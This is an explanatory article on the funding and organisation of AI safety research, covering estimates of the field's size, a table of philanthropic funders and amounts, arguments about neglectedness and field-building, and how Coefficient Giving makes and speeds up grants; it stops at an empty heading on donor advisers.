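# How AI safety research is funded and organised

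## The field, its size and its money

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Technical researchers measure whether a model has dangerous abilities, study the computations inside neural networks (interpretability), and look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Others work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions under which companies build and release such systems. The field began around 2000 at a small institute funded by donations. More than a thousand people now work in it at nonprofits, universities, AI companies and government bodies, and philanthropists expect to give it well over a billion dollars in 2026.

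A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. A fellowship pays someone to learn or do research under a mentor, usually for weeks to months. An institute is a lasting organisation that employs researchers, and it may be independent or part of a university, a government or a company. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, means bringing people, money and institutions into a research area rather than doing the research itself.

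### What counts as AI safety research

There is no agreed definition of AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad one, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including studies of biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and misinformation. They think many people in the field would probably accept this definition if asked, yet in practice often speak as though the subject were catastrophic risk from future systems and treat the other topics as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want practice to move towards the definition, partly because the boundaries of a discipline affect who works with whom and which experts politicians hear.

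Large funders and the people who count researchers mostly stay close to the narrow sense of AI safety, which covers severe harm from advanced systems. That choice affects the measured size of the field more than any refinement of the counting method. Even in the narrow sense, what counts as safety research changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, started as a safety topic and is now an ordinary step in building chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions arise and fade, reports 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to its having become standard practice. A census could include or exclude everyone who wrote those preprints without getting any facts wrong, but including them would make the field look far larger.

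### How many people

Estimates of the field's size usually count full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers who add up to one. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the total at about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the 2025 total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

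He found the organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and checked their websites. He based each number on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, though he has described the last step as an intuitive guess. In 2025 he listed 67 active technical organisations with an estimated 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500. The largest entries are public bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs and 25 in governance, and the European AI Office, with 50.

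This figure measures the staff of AI safety organisations, as a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out in a comment that McAleese accepted. Not all of them do research, so counting only researchers would lower the figure. The technical list includes 20 FTEs at MATS, which runs a fellowship, and 18 at Constellation, a research centre and workspace. The non-technical list includes about 80 FTEs at groups that McAleese classes as advocacy, and 15 at Open Philanthropy, a funder.

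Other errors make the count too low, and the Berkeley researcher expected these to outweigh the overcounting. University scientists may spend all their time on safety problems without using the label or belonging to a centre that does. Chinese groups are largely missing. His own centre is listed with 10 FTEs, but he would have said about 18. Company staff are even harder to count. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which together make up only 15% of the technical total. He counted teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and inferred their size partly from research agendas and publications. An engineer who spends a third of her week on safety is not counted, and he acknowledged that there could be many such people. The non-technical list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic.

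The list also overcounts staff, mostly at broad institutes. It includes the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs, but a staff member there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them work on the relevant risks.

The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical field and got 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. A straight line fitted the non-technical field well, and he converted this to roughly 30% a year. All these rates are lower than the roughly 40% a year implied by the rise from 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. His 2025 model assigns each organisation its present size for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind enters with 30 safety staff in 2010. This inflates the early figures and so understates growth. When a commenter who remembered 2015 objected that the figure for that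 year was too high, McAleese agreed. Comparing the two totals overstates growth, because the later search found organisations that the first had missed. The true rate probably lies between the fitted rates and 40%.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, independently estimated the field's size at the start of this period. Its *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) also put the number working directly on the problem at about 400, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but described that number as highly uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

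Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2026. If McAleese's growth rates had continued, the field would have reached about 1,400 FTEs by that autumn. With 40% growth, it would have reached about 1,550. These extrapolations don't account for the sharp rise in funding.

### Who gives the money

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The best single overview of the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from Manifund, a nonprofit that operates an open grants platform. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition.

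| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B | Funder's own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | Large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M | Target, from hiring material since removed |
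| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit's own funds | $30M | $100M | Upper end of its plan, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of over a dozen donors | No figure | $100M | Target; over $60M mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller funders | $0 | $45M | Platform's forecast for its first round |
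| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | Negligible | $11M | Extrapolated from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | No figure | About $10M | Estimate, from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
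| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6M | $8M | Extrapolated from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations; successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Rests on what the old fund had left |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half in each year. These totals are too high because some dollars appear in more than one row. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The totals also include some money that doesn't go to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, assigns about 86% of that year's money to AI, which would make the fund's 2025 row nearer $30 million than $35 million.

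Some of the projections are uncertain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled the rise in Longview's published lifetime total between the end of 2025 and June 2026 to get about $350 million for the year. The November edition uses Longview's stated aim instead and gives $200 million, so the change of method lowered the projection by $150 million within a few months. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is even less certain. It starts from a statement in June that more than $130 million of grants was close to final, and by 1 November the foundation had not named the recipients.

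The funders also differ greatly in grant size. Coefficient's $409 million was spread over 232 grants, an average of nearly $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000, while Manifund supported 144 projects with an average of about $41,000 each. A researcher who needs six months' salary is therefore likely to apply to a different funder than an institute that needs a new building.

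The table leaves out the budgets of government institutes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, both of which are large sources of funding. Manifund's totals also exclude some donors. One is the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million of grants in 2025. Another is the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

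Manifund has tried to collect the whole history of AI safety funding in a database. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reported $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants at the launch in August. By November, the database listed $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants, though part of the increase may come from older grants that the compilers had not found by the launch. Where funders publish nothing, the database includes rough estimates, marked as such.

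### Coefficient Giving's own series

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, as much as in all of 2025. A single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, nearly equals its 2024 total. These totals exclude biosecurity, which had a separate budget of $65 million in 2025.

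Commitments are promises of money, often spread over several years. The $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three years, and the more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two. If large multi-year grants cluster in 2026, recipients' spending will rise later and more gradually than the series does.

The $351 million for 2025 differs from the $409 million in the table because the two figures cover different categories of grants. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds: $324.3 million from Navigating Transformative AI and $85.0 million from Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. The second fund covers catastrophic risk in general, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI. Coefficient's own figure covers the work of certain teams, and its description does not mention AI policy, which the organisation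 also supports. Subtracting one fund from Manifund's total does not give Coefficient's figure, because the public lists are incomplete. The $351 million is more than the total listed for the AI fund in 2025, and the grant to Resolution was still missing from the database in November 2026. Coefficient's series is better for measuring growth over time, since it applies one definition to all three years, while the bulletin is better for comparing funders. The bulletin's figure for 2025 was $400 million in an earlier edition and has changed as Coefficient added old grants to its lists or reclassified them.

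### Chronology

The first donor-funded institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. DeepMind followed in 2010, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and MATS all started in 2021. The FTX Future Fund opened and collapsed in 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Lightcone Commons and the grant to Resolution were announced in July 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August. In September, Coefficient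 called for founders of new organisations under the name Project Tailwind, Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the largest round in its history.

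## The argument for building a neglected field

People who put money or careers into AI safety often justify the choice by pointing to how little anyone else is doing. A problem is neglected if few people and little money go towards solving it. Importance is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem, and tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which accounts in some way for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes, so it is both important and neglected. But many scientists think it is very hard to solve, which makes it less attractive to work on.

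Holden Karnofsky developed this way of comparing causes around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to the forum entry *ITN framework*. The argument is therefore about as old as the field's largest funder. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

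The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra million dollars increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10%, but increases a $1 billion field's resources by only 0.1%.

Applied to AI safety, the argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI could do severe harm, and research can make that less likely.
2. Few people and little money go to such research.
3. Returns diminish. People take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar or person achieves less than the one before.

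If all three hold, a further dollar or person does unusually much good.

### What a tenfold rise in funding does

People usually model diminishing returns by assuming that the benefit rises with the logarithm of spending. If x is what the field spends and V is the good it does, then V = k ln x plus a constant, where k depends on how important and tractable the problem is. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this curve, k/x, so a tenfold rise in funding cuts that value to a tenth. Another million dollars adds about 0.01k when the field spends $100 million, but only about 0.001k when it spends $1 billion. The total good still grows, but going from $100 million to $1 billion adds only as much (about 2.3k) as going from $10 million to $100 million, at ten times the cost.

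Cotton-Barratt defended logarithmic returns as a rough law for areas made up of many different problems. One of his examples is American drug research, where new drugs arrived at a fairly steady pace while spending grew exponentially. He expects the law to break down at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher. He cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such a count measures progress. AI safety may be young enough for the square-root model to fit better, in which case a tenfold rise in funding would cut the value of a further dollar only to about a third.

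The premise that little money goes to AI safety has weakened most, now that yearly giving exceeds $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone have risen about sixfold since 2024. All else equal, a sixfold rise would reduce the value of a further dollar to about a sixth of its 2024 level under logarithmic returns, and to about two fifths under square-root returns. The fall is smaller if returns depend on all the money the field has ever spent, an assumption that may suit research better because results accumulate. If a field spends $100 million a year for ten years and then $1 billion in one year, its total spending doubles, and the value of a further dollar halves under logarithmic returns.

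AI safety is shorter of people than of money. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten and a lower score means a more crowded problem. A problem that receives $1 billion a year scores 4, and one with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6. AI safety roughly fits both descriptions. When the two scores differ, the rule is to use the lower one, because it reflects where most of the resources are. That makes the field ten times as crowded as its headcount suggests. This seems right for a donor, but the headcount is more useful to someone choosing a career, because funding produces research only once someone is hired to do it.

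Other things have changed too. If severe harm has become more likely, or if today's models let researchers test ideas they could once only theorise about, then k has risen and offsets part of the fall. 80,000 Hours also points out that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff. The formula doesn't include that comparison, because x is only what safety research receives. The industry's growth strengthens the case for giving only if it makes safety research more important or more tractable.

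Neglect has also become weaker evidence that a project is worth funding. It is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* uses a simple model to show that neglect is a poor guide when other funders have similar values, know the area and act fairly rationally. When hardly any donors looked at AI safety, a promising project could easily go unfunded. If a project is unfunded in 2026, several well-informed grantmakers (the people who investigate proposals and recommend or decide which to fund) may have considered it and been unconvinced.

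*Against neglectedness* raises a different problem, which is that progress in some causes does little good until all the parts are in place. In early 2020 nobody had spent anything on a COVID vaccine, yet raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more. If preventing harm from AI is like this, the returns to extra funding could still be rising, and the small budgets of earlier years would have been a reason for donors to stay away.

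### The multiplier argument

Someone entering AI safety can do research or bring in others to do it. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues for bringing in others. She compares spending a short time on research with spending it persuading an equally able friend to do research for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend almost doubles one's lifetime impact. If persuasion takes six months of a 40-year career, the result is 39.5 years of one's own work plus 40 of the friend's, compared with 40 for someone who only does research.

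Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability to join the field. An outstanding researcher who can attract only average ones gains much less than a factor of two. Her main evidence about persuasion is a survey of what influenced people's careers, and she has no rigorous method for estimating the value of the research forgone. She thinks many recent hires at organisations such as Redwood Research, the evaluation group METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help to lead field-building organisations and would do more good that way. She is judging her own line of work, since her team gave away over $150 million for field-building in 2025. When she put the claim to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, he replied that anyone with that ability should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know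 how many people had it.

The friend might also have joined without any persuasion, so the relevant measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If persuasion raises the chance of a career in AI safety by 10 percentage points, it adds four expected years instead of 40. The total of 43.5 years is still more than 40, and in this example persuasion breaks even if it raises the chance by only 1.25 points.

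80,000 Hours applies a similar discount to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a staff of seven. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of these people about 10% more likely to join the field, which would make BlueDot responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The figure of nearly 1,000 looks high because it is close to McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025. Either BlueDot's courses reached nearly everyone in the field, or 80,000 Hours defines AI safety jobs more broadly than McAleese does.

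### If everyone recruits

The multiplier argument is self-defeating if everyone follows it. If every recruit recruits others and nobody does research, the field grows without preventing any harm, because a recruiter's impact comes from the work that others eventually do. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt calls it obvious that movement building cannot always be better than direct work, and says the difficulty is in comparing the two.

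As a rough comparison, suppose a recruiter brings in one equally able researcher every two years who would not otherwise have come, and that research helps only if it is done before some deadline, such as the arrival of very powerful AI. With ten years left, a year of recruiting adds half a researcher for ten years, or five years of research, while the recruiter could have done only one year of research in that time. With two years left, it adds one year of research, the same as the recruiter could have done. In this example, recruiting is therefore most useful early on, and with less than two years left the recruiter would add more by doing research.

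How much short timelines matter depends on how quickly newcomers become useful. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who started in the next year would always be worse at research than AI systems. Asked about short timelines, Bergal replied that they mainly weaken the case for working with much younger people, such as high-school students, because she had often seen others do useful work within a year of getting involved.

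The comparison also leaves out recruits' need for mentors and jobs, which a field without researchers could not provide. A larger community is not always better, either. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the ideal might be to include most of the people who are very well placed to contribute and few others, because additional people make it harder for the core to coordinate.

AI safety is far from the point where everyone is recruiting. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 people in research and about 300 in other kinds of work in 2026. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy institute that received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. This evidence supports moving some people from research to field-building,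 though it doesn't show how many.

### Recruits who speed up AI development

Some recruits end up working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, and so may bring the danger closer. A common reply is that recruitment can still lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme adds 1,000 people who split evenly between the two. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter who gave Bergal's readers this example made up the numbers and thought an even split very pessimistic.

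A better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is beneficial only under certain assumptions about how much good or harm each group does. The programme in the example raises the number of safety researchers by 50% and that of capabilities researchers by 5%. If the good and the harm each grow with the logarithm of the number of researchers responsible, with weights a and b, the programme adds 0.41a of good and 0.05b of harm, and is worthwhile unless b is more than eight times a. But each researcher might instead have the same effect regardless of how many others there are. In that case, if a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, adding 500 of each does no net good, even though the ratio improves.

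In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS fellowship, estimated that one more typical MATS scholar in safety is worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence and safety has more easy problems left. He also thought that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, in which case MATS isn't responsible for all their later capabilities work. In a more recent comment, someone at MATS put the figure closer to 100 and reported that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Even on Kidd's lower estimate, MATS would do far more good than harm. But both estimates are judgements by people who run the programme, and both depend on sorting jobs cleanly into safety and capabilities. That can be hard, as it is for work on reinforcement learning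 from human feedback, which was once a safety topic.

Averages may also hide the most harmful cases. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, grew out of efforts to recruit people concerned about catastrophic risk, and that field-building has probably done much more harm than good if those companies count among its results. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the wider movement concerned with these risks. She thinks that without that movement, the world would have gained little time and would face the same risks with less understanding of them. She expects any such effect to be much smaller in future, now that AI attracts so much money and interest. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it plausible, though not obvious, that the total effect has been negative. He would judge each programme by whether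 it places people where incentives favour building more powerful AI or where they favour helping others understand the situation accurately.

Limiting the field's growth also has drawbacks. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that argued against mass movement building because it would lower the field's quality. The leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year.

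### Spending now or later

Donors must also decide when to give. Money they invest can pay for more research later, while money they spend now pays for research that will be ready if very powerful AI comes soon. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to calculate the best spending schedule. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

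Other models support slower spending. Cook and Corlouer cite earlier work on the "patient philanthropist", who values the future almost as much as the present and therefore invests now to give more later. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate stays at or below 5% a year even if AGI is likely to come soon, though the author admits that the model is wrong. The results depend heavily on when AGI arrives and how fast returns diminish, and nobody knows either precisely.

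A more recent argument for giving early is that other donors may soon give much more. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) observed that many Anthropic employees share his outlook on giving and may soon have a great deal of money. He usually gives away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings as well, because he expected earlier donations to do much more good. The formula k/x gives the same result, since a dollar is worth more before x rises than after. With k unchanged, a dollar held back in 2024 would have had to grow about sixfold by 2026 to keep pace with Coefficient Giving's commitments, far more than an ordinary investment returns.

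Coefficient Giving also expects new donors, and adds a reason to give early that doesn't depend on diminishing returns: "Organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans." It concludes that money now is worth more than money in two years. An institute with 10 researchers that can at most double its staff each year needs more than three years to reach 100, however much money arrives in the third year. This is a good reason to fund growth and training early, since more money will be of little use if there is nobody to spend it on, but a weaker reason to hurry with grants to organisations that don't plan to grow.

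The same limit applies to money given today. An organisation that can't hire quickly also can't spend a large grant both quickly and well. Coefficient says that its own staff time is the main constraint on what it can achieve, and that it doesn't know how much new money will come, or when. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant from Coefficient. If the new donors haven't appeared when that grant runs out, Epoch will have to shrink unless Coefficient renews it.

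## Grants chosen by a foundation's own staff

A few people who work for Coefficient mainly decide whether Epoch gets its next grant. One of them investigates the proposal and recommends it to a senior colleague, who approves or refuses it. Government research agencies more often use peer review, in which outside specialists score many applications and the agency funds those that score best. While peer reviewers mostly judge an application as it stands, a grantmaker can also change it, for instance by suggesting a larger budget, cutting one line of work or making the second year's money depend on a milestone.

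Staff also chose the grants in Coefficient's open call on AI governance. The call listed its criteria and let staff consult outside advisers, but staff weighed each application as a whole and made the decision themselves.

Helen Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, explained why Open Philanthropy worked this way when she managed its grant process. A grantmaker who follows a field closely can see the value of work that lacks easily demonstrable evidence. A grant for such work becomes harder to make as more people have to understand the case for it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy added a rule on how far senior staff would trust a programme officer, the person in charge of grants in one area. Senior staff had to understand and support at least 50% of the officer's grantmaking. Another 40% could consist of grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% needed only basic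 checks. An officer with $20 million a year could therefore commit $2 million without convincing senior staff.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, made the general argument for taking such risks. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), so Open Philanthropy would see them as equally promising. If the risky grant had a 12% chance of success, its expected value would rise to 600 and it would be the better choice, despite an 88% chance of failure.

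Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy is risky, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He concluded that a funder seeking such successes should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts. It should also have few decision-makers, because a compromise among many people is unlikely to be an outstanding bet. He accepted that this approach raised the risk of favouring friends and listening only to like-minded people, and relied on disclosure and a deliberate search for opposing views to limit that risk.

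Coefficient counts the MATS fellowship among its hits. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, recalls that the first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when a few students were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. But a few successes picked by the funder itself can't show that its strategy works, since any funder that makes enough grants will have some.

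A run of failures is also hard to interpret. If one funder succeeds with 10% of its grants and another with 5%, the better one still has a 12% chance of no successes in 20 grants, and the worse one has a 36% chance. It would take many more grants to tell them apart. This would be even harder in AI safety, because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe and nobody can easily tell whether a particular grant helped.

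Grants can also fail together. If ten grants each have a 10% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI becomes dangerous, that chance could be as low as 10%, even though the expected number of successes is the same.

The possibility of harm lowers a grant's expected value. If Karnofsky's risky grant also had a 5% chance of causing 6,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 200. Karnofsky advised grantmakers to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best. One critic of Coefficient thinks its 2017 grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight.

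### From first contact to approval

Grant proposals reach Coefficient's staff by several routes, but most then go through a similar investigation. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes this process before the organisation sped it up in 2026. The investigator asks what the applicant would do, why it would help, what could go wrong and how they would use grants of different sizes. This typically took one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for a complex grant. The investigator then made the case in writing to a manager and senior leaders, who often decided within one or two weeks. Coefficient then recommends approved grants to a body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks. More than 99.5% of approved grants were paid, and in most of the other cases the applicant had asked to cancel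 or postpone.

In an open call, the applicant contacts the foundation first. For Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), on technical safety research, applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who passed sent a full proposal with their research plans and a budget. For small grants, staff expected to need only a short video call as well, while larger grants required more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. In 2024, American universities then waited a median of 50 days for payment. The process would therefore take a university researcher about four months, plus the time spent writing the proposal.

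Staff judgement influenced Open Philanthropy's call for proposals before anyone applied. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marked its favourites, and acknowledged that it had leaned towards topics its evaluators knew. It expected to spend about $40 million, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

A renewal usually begins with the person who investigated the previous grant. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving advised past recipients to contact that person directly. The investigator has often checked in with them about every six months, and Coefficient doesn't normally require written reports. The new investigation focuses on progress since the last grant. If the amount isn't much larger, staff can skip the early step in which an investigator asks senior colleagues whether an idea is worth pursuing. In another programme, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient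 was formerly called, aimed to start renewals at least three months before the money ran out. It also often gave organisations it was dropping a final year of funding, which wasn't guaranteed, so that they had time to find another donor.

Finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't yet exist takes far more staff time per dollar. A grantmaker identifies something the field lacks, describes an organisation that could provide it, looks for someone to run it and helps that person get started. Coefficient's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard of AI companies and better technology for checking that parties to an AI agreement keep to it.

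Project Tailwind adds a public call to this search. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* also announces talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days with other organisations. Someone who applies through the website first fills in a short form. Staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal and then to a short pitch meeting, after which they aim to decide quickly. The strongest candidates may go straight to the meeting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three sizes of grant:

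- $200,000 to $2 million, usually for nine to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team
- $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to $200 million or more for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record.

A founder whose idea is going well can apply for the next size after three months.

Tailwind is less cautious than the governance call, which Coefficient closed in January 2026 to free staff for more proactive work. In the governance call, Coefficient discouraged new organisations with broad aims, usually preferred to begin with $200,000 to $2 million a year, and planned to answer everyone who applied. Through Tailwind, it seeks new organisations and can fund them on a far larger scale, but its staff don't expect to answer every submission and automatically filter out those their systems identify as AI-written.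 Coefficient writes in *We want the world's top talent at the helm* that it expects many of its best leads to come from scouts, referrals and events. That may favour people its staff and their contacts already know.

### Faster and larger grants in 2026

In 2016, every Open Philanthropy grant formally needed approval from both Cari Tuna and Karnofsky. Coefficient Giving now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It has also shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

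One of the quickest grants was an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after its first conversation with him. The $160 million grant to Geoffrey Irving's Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Under the old process, the investigation alone usually took four to six months for a complex grant.

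Coefficient awarded more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI, both organisations it already knew well. Epoch's three-year grant is more than double what it received from Coefficient over the previous four years, so its yearly support is now more than two and a half times what it was.

Fast grant decisions matter most if little time is left before very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in three years, deciding four months sooner saves a ninth of that time. Faster investigations also let each grantmaker handle more grants, and a quick answer helps a founder who must decide whether to leave a job.

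Although the investigation was short, grantmakers could look at years of the founders' work. Irving had been chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other founders that Resolution lists came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group. But grantmakers had almost nothing by which to judge Resolution as an organisation. It dates from June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), and it announced the grant in July.

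Requiring fewer approvals makes a foundation less likely to reject good proposals but more likely to fund bad ones. Suppose each approver independently rejects half of the bad proposals and a fifth of the good ones. If two approvers must both approve a proposal, 25% of the bad proposals and 64% of the good ones get through, compared with 50% and 80% with one approver. Which is better depends on how many bad proposals reach the approvers and how much harm or waste they cause. If the second approver knows the same people and trusts the same arguments as the first, they will catch fewer mistakes than this example assumes, so Coefficient loses less by dropping one.

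Some checks on staff decisions remain. Resolution can count on $108 million, but the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to disclose relevant ties to family, close friends, past employers and others. Its legal team can then recommend an independent review or that the investigator withdraw. The mildest measure is to tell the other approvers, which is a weaker safeguard when there is only one. The final legal checks can stop an unlawful payment, but the 99.5% approval rate suggests they rarely overturn a judgement about a project's merits.

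Outsiders can check less about grants chosen this way. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer wrote about every grant in detail. *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that Open Philanthropy leaves some grants out altogether, for instance to protect recipients' safety or privacy. One critic complained that it gave too little information on a $10.7 million grant to Redwood in 2022. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of fast and slow grants, and the large grants of 2026 are too recent to judge by their results.

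### Donor advisers

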